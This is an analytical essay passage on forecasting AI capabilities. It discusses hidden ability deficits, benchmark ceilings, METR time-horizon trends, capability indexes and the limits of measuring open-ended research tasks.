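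Evaluators should test more conditions, as a defender of the outcome-only view could reply, but they can't test them all. Ten tools that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, even before anyone changes the task, and some of the tools that matter may not exist yet. Knowing what an agent relies on helps evaluators choose which conditions to test. They can find this out without looking inside the model, by taking away a tool, changing a cue or forbidding written reasoning and seeing how the agent's success rate changes.

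Knowing this also helps a company choose a safeguard. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* could both answer hazard questions when given a suitable document. Without such documents, a filtered model loses most of this ability, while an unfiltered model still has what it learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore let trusted researchers connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology and keep the database closed to everyone else.

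## What hidden deficits do to forecasts

Many forecasters predict what AI models will be able to do in a few years by extending a trend in test scores. If scores are rising because one ability is improving while another is not, this method can give the wrong date for when models will be able to do a task.

### A stall and a jump

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a good reader can answer 75% of the questions on a test of picture understanding from their wording alone, while the other 25% require both language and vision. A developer releases five models, each with language ability one unit higher than the last and vision ability still at −2. A sixth model has the same language ability as the fifth but much better vision. The example uses the formulas for compensatory and bottlenecked items, with all weights set to 1 and all difficulties set to 0.

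| Model | Language | Vision | Questions answerable from wording | Questions that need the picture | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 27% | 9% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 73% | 11% | 58% |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 88% | 12% | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | 95% | 12% | 74% |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | over 99% | 87% | 97% |

A forecaster who sees only the total scores might fit the first three with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%. The curve predicts 87% for model 5, which actually scores 74%. Further gains in language alone could never raise the score above 78%. After seeing the scores level off, the forecaster might conclude that progress is ending, just before better vision raises the score to 97% in a single release.

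The scores on questions that need the picture hardly moved from the start, so a forecaster could have used them to see the stall coming early, but not to predict when a developer would fix vision.

The 78% ceiling also depends on what tools the models have. If a new program described pictures well enough for models to answer half of the remaining questions from text, the ceiling would rise to 89% even if the models' vision didn't improve.

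### Whether missing faculties will bind

Forecasters disagree about whether AI performance on real work has a ceiling like this. On one view, missing abilities will eventually limit performance, so forecast dates extrapolated from benchmarks are too early. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking workarounds for broad ability, which is a reason to hold this view. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that progress concentrates in abilities with plentiful training data and tests, and stalls where these are scarce.

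On the other view, substitutes improve too, so a weak faculty may never limit performance. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 with agent software to do better than GPT-5 on the ten-faculty profile, especially on memory. Developers also repair weaknesses directly. For example, GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at on-the-spot reasoning, though not at long-term memory storage.

Todd doesn't think better software will be enough, because some of the gaps seem to be in the models' own skills. He also suspects that a model could get full marks on the profile and still lack abilities that are hard to test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their profile does not directly predict automation. A model with a low score for memory might still do a job that needs little memory, or one where notes are enough.

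### Time horizons

Much of the debate is about the time horizon, a measure Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimated how long a task could be before a model's success rate fell to 50%. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario called the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

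So far the trend has not stalled. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found about the same rate, a doubling every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

Forecasts of this measure have not generally predicted progress too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though it comes from a harder set of tasks. All these estimates are rough, and the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

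One reason for the uncertainty, which METR (2026) noted in January, is that its tests included relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

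### How success falls with length

A 50% horizon doesn't show how a model does on much shorter or longer tasks. Mineault and colleagues investigated this by comparing it with the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the ratio of the two lengths would be:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for METR's human testers. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed much the same. Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but are no better at the self-monitoring that lets people notice and recover from mistakes.

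The table shows what their fitted curves imply for tasks much shorter and much longer than the 50% horizon.

| | Success on tasks a tenth as long | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 93% | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 87% | 4% |
| Human testers | 74% | 20% |

Relative to their own 50% horizons, people do much better than models on far longer tasks but worse on much shorter ones. Recovery from mistakes could explain the first result but not the second. Some testers may have failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length, such as losing interest, which would also flatten the human curve. The unchanged ratio is therefore only weak evidence that models lack a particular faculty. The ratio still matters for forecasting long projects, because a model with a one-day horizon may succeed at very few two-week tasks.

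### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Developers train models using automatic checks, which are hard to write when success takes months to confirm or has no clear definition, as in choosing a research direction. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on tasks that are hard to check.

Work that passes an automatic check may still be unusable. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce an acceptable repair for about 40% of the problems. Maintainers would probably accept more if the agents could revise their work after comments, as human programmers do.

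In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to improve quickly and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

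METR's November tests also included open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently, a design can meet METR's standard even if its staff wouldn't use it.

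These ratings show improvement but not how fast it is, so we can't use them to determine whether the gap is growing. Open-ended performance could rise every year and still fall further behind if checkable performance rises faster.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures agents on the company's own research work instead of a benchmark. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

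| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programming is usually one of the models' strengths, so the difference between checkable and open-ended work doesn't fully explain the unevenness.

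The four figures in the table allow a rough comparison with METR's trend, assuming that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Under these assumptions, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months.

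On this estimate, METR's 27-hour horizon is about 12 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by about 13 months at METR's rate of growth. If the two horizons kept growing at their different rates, the gap would nearly double within a year. Two groups of tasks in each of two months are too few to tell which is happening, and the two organizations didn't test the same models on the same work.

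*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds a larger gap. Extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Those longer horizons are estimates based on each model's score on a general capability index, not direct measurements by METR. An 80% standard is also hard to meet if some tasks are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as assigned, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That could make the 80% horizon very short even for a capable agent.

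### Capability indexes

Those estimates use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. This number is useful because benchmark scores tend to rise together. In Zhu's analysis, a simple average of other benchmarks predicted scores on professional and agentic work almost as well as three separate factors did.

But predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others is easier than predicting how well it will do a job, which may require an ability that none of the benchmarks test. An index can also rise only because language ability improved, as the total score does in the illustration.

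Using an index to measure the speed of progress can also be misleading. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps in the way a temperature scale does. A higher score may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If the step from 140 to 150 points is harder than the step from 130 to 140, a model series that gains ten points a year is speeding up, even though its graph is a straight line.

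This affects one of the most discussed findings of late 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

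METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's evidence went beyond the index, but outsiders can't check most of it. Not having seen a bottleneck so far is also only mild reassurance about the future. In the illustration, the first three scores rise by 18 points each time, with no sign of the ceiling.

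### Abilities that benchmarks seldom test

To find out what developers' tests leave out, Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They had GPT-5.2 sort the benchmarks by the mental functions they test, using an existing three-level scheme. Few benchmarks tested functions from the level AI researchers have explored least, which includes flexible thinking, social reasoning and lifelong learning. Two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires working out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which models deal with customers.

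One of their own experiments shows how such a weakness can spoil otherwise skilled work. They asked models to build a web application for practicing three chess endgames in which one move wins. The models wrote competent code to display the board and move the pieces, but most often failed because the positions were invalid. In separate sessions, Claude Code kept repeating a failing approach despite feedback, when it could have checked the positions with the chess software it had already imported.

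Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may not make this mistake. But their survey may understate the problem, because the scheme lists visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, even though Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 6-year-olds on the BabyVision test. A survey based on that assumption can't detect when models use language skills to make up for poor vision.

One proposal is to train models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. Nobody knows whether this would work. If it did, a neglected ability could improve suddenly, and a forecast based on trends in today's benchmarks would not predict the improvement.

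### A delay or a lasting limit

The evidence so far fits a delay in progress better than a lasting limit. On checkable software tasks, no missing ability has stopped time horizons from growing. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents are well behind the benchmark trend but improving quickly. Open-ended research is the best candidate for a lasting limit, but there have been only a few tests of it, and they show some improvement.

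The abilities that models use as substitutes may also be improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. Their perplexity (lower is better) fell by about 2% a year until early 2026 and by about 14% a year after that, or by about 0.022 and 0.156 a year on a log scale. Because the text is code, the result doesn't show that vision or long-term memory improved, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for progress in every ability.

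People can also supply what a model lacks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot study of one task with a checkable result, but it shows that a better model can speed up research while people still provide some of the judgment.

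OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Weak judgment in models therefore delays full automation more than it delays faster research.

A hidden deficit can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose human judgment takes up 20% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, and it can't go more than five times as fast however much AI speeds up the other work.

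### Forecasting by faculty

A better forecast would start with a separate trend for each ability, based on questions that a model can't answer by using its other strengths. Evaluators would have to give comparable tests to several generations of models and include abilities on which every model currently fails. They would also have to repeat the tests with and without tools, since a model's note-taking may improve faster than its memory.

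The forecaster would then need to know what the job demands and how those demands combine. Benchmarks alone aren't enough to establish this, so someone also has to watch agents do the real work, record why they fail, and check whether they can finish when given what was missing, such as a correct plan or a reminder of an earlier decision.

Suppose a research job requires both coding and judgment. An agent's coding ability exceeds what the job needs by 3 units, while its judgment falls short by 2. The agent would succeed 95% of the time if a researcher supplied sound judgment, but only 11% of the time on its own. If its coding improves by one unit a year and its judgment by half a unit, the agent will need about four years to reach 50% on its own. Doubling the rate of progress in coding would hardly change that date, but doubling the rate for judgment would bring it forward by two years.
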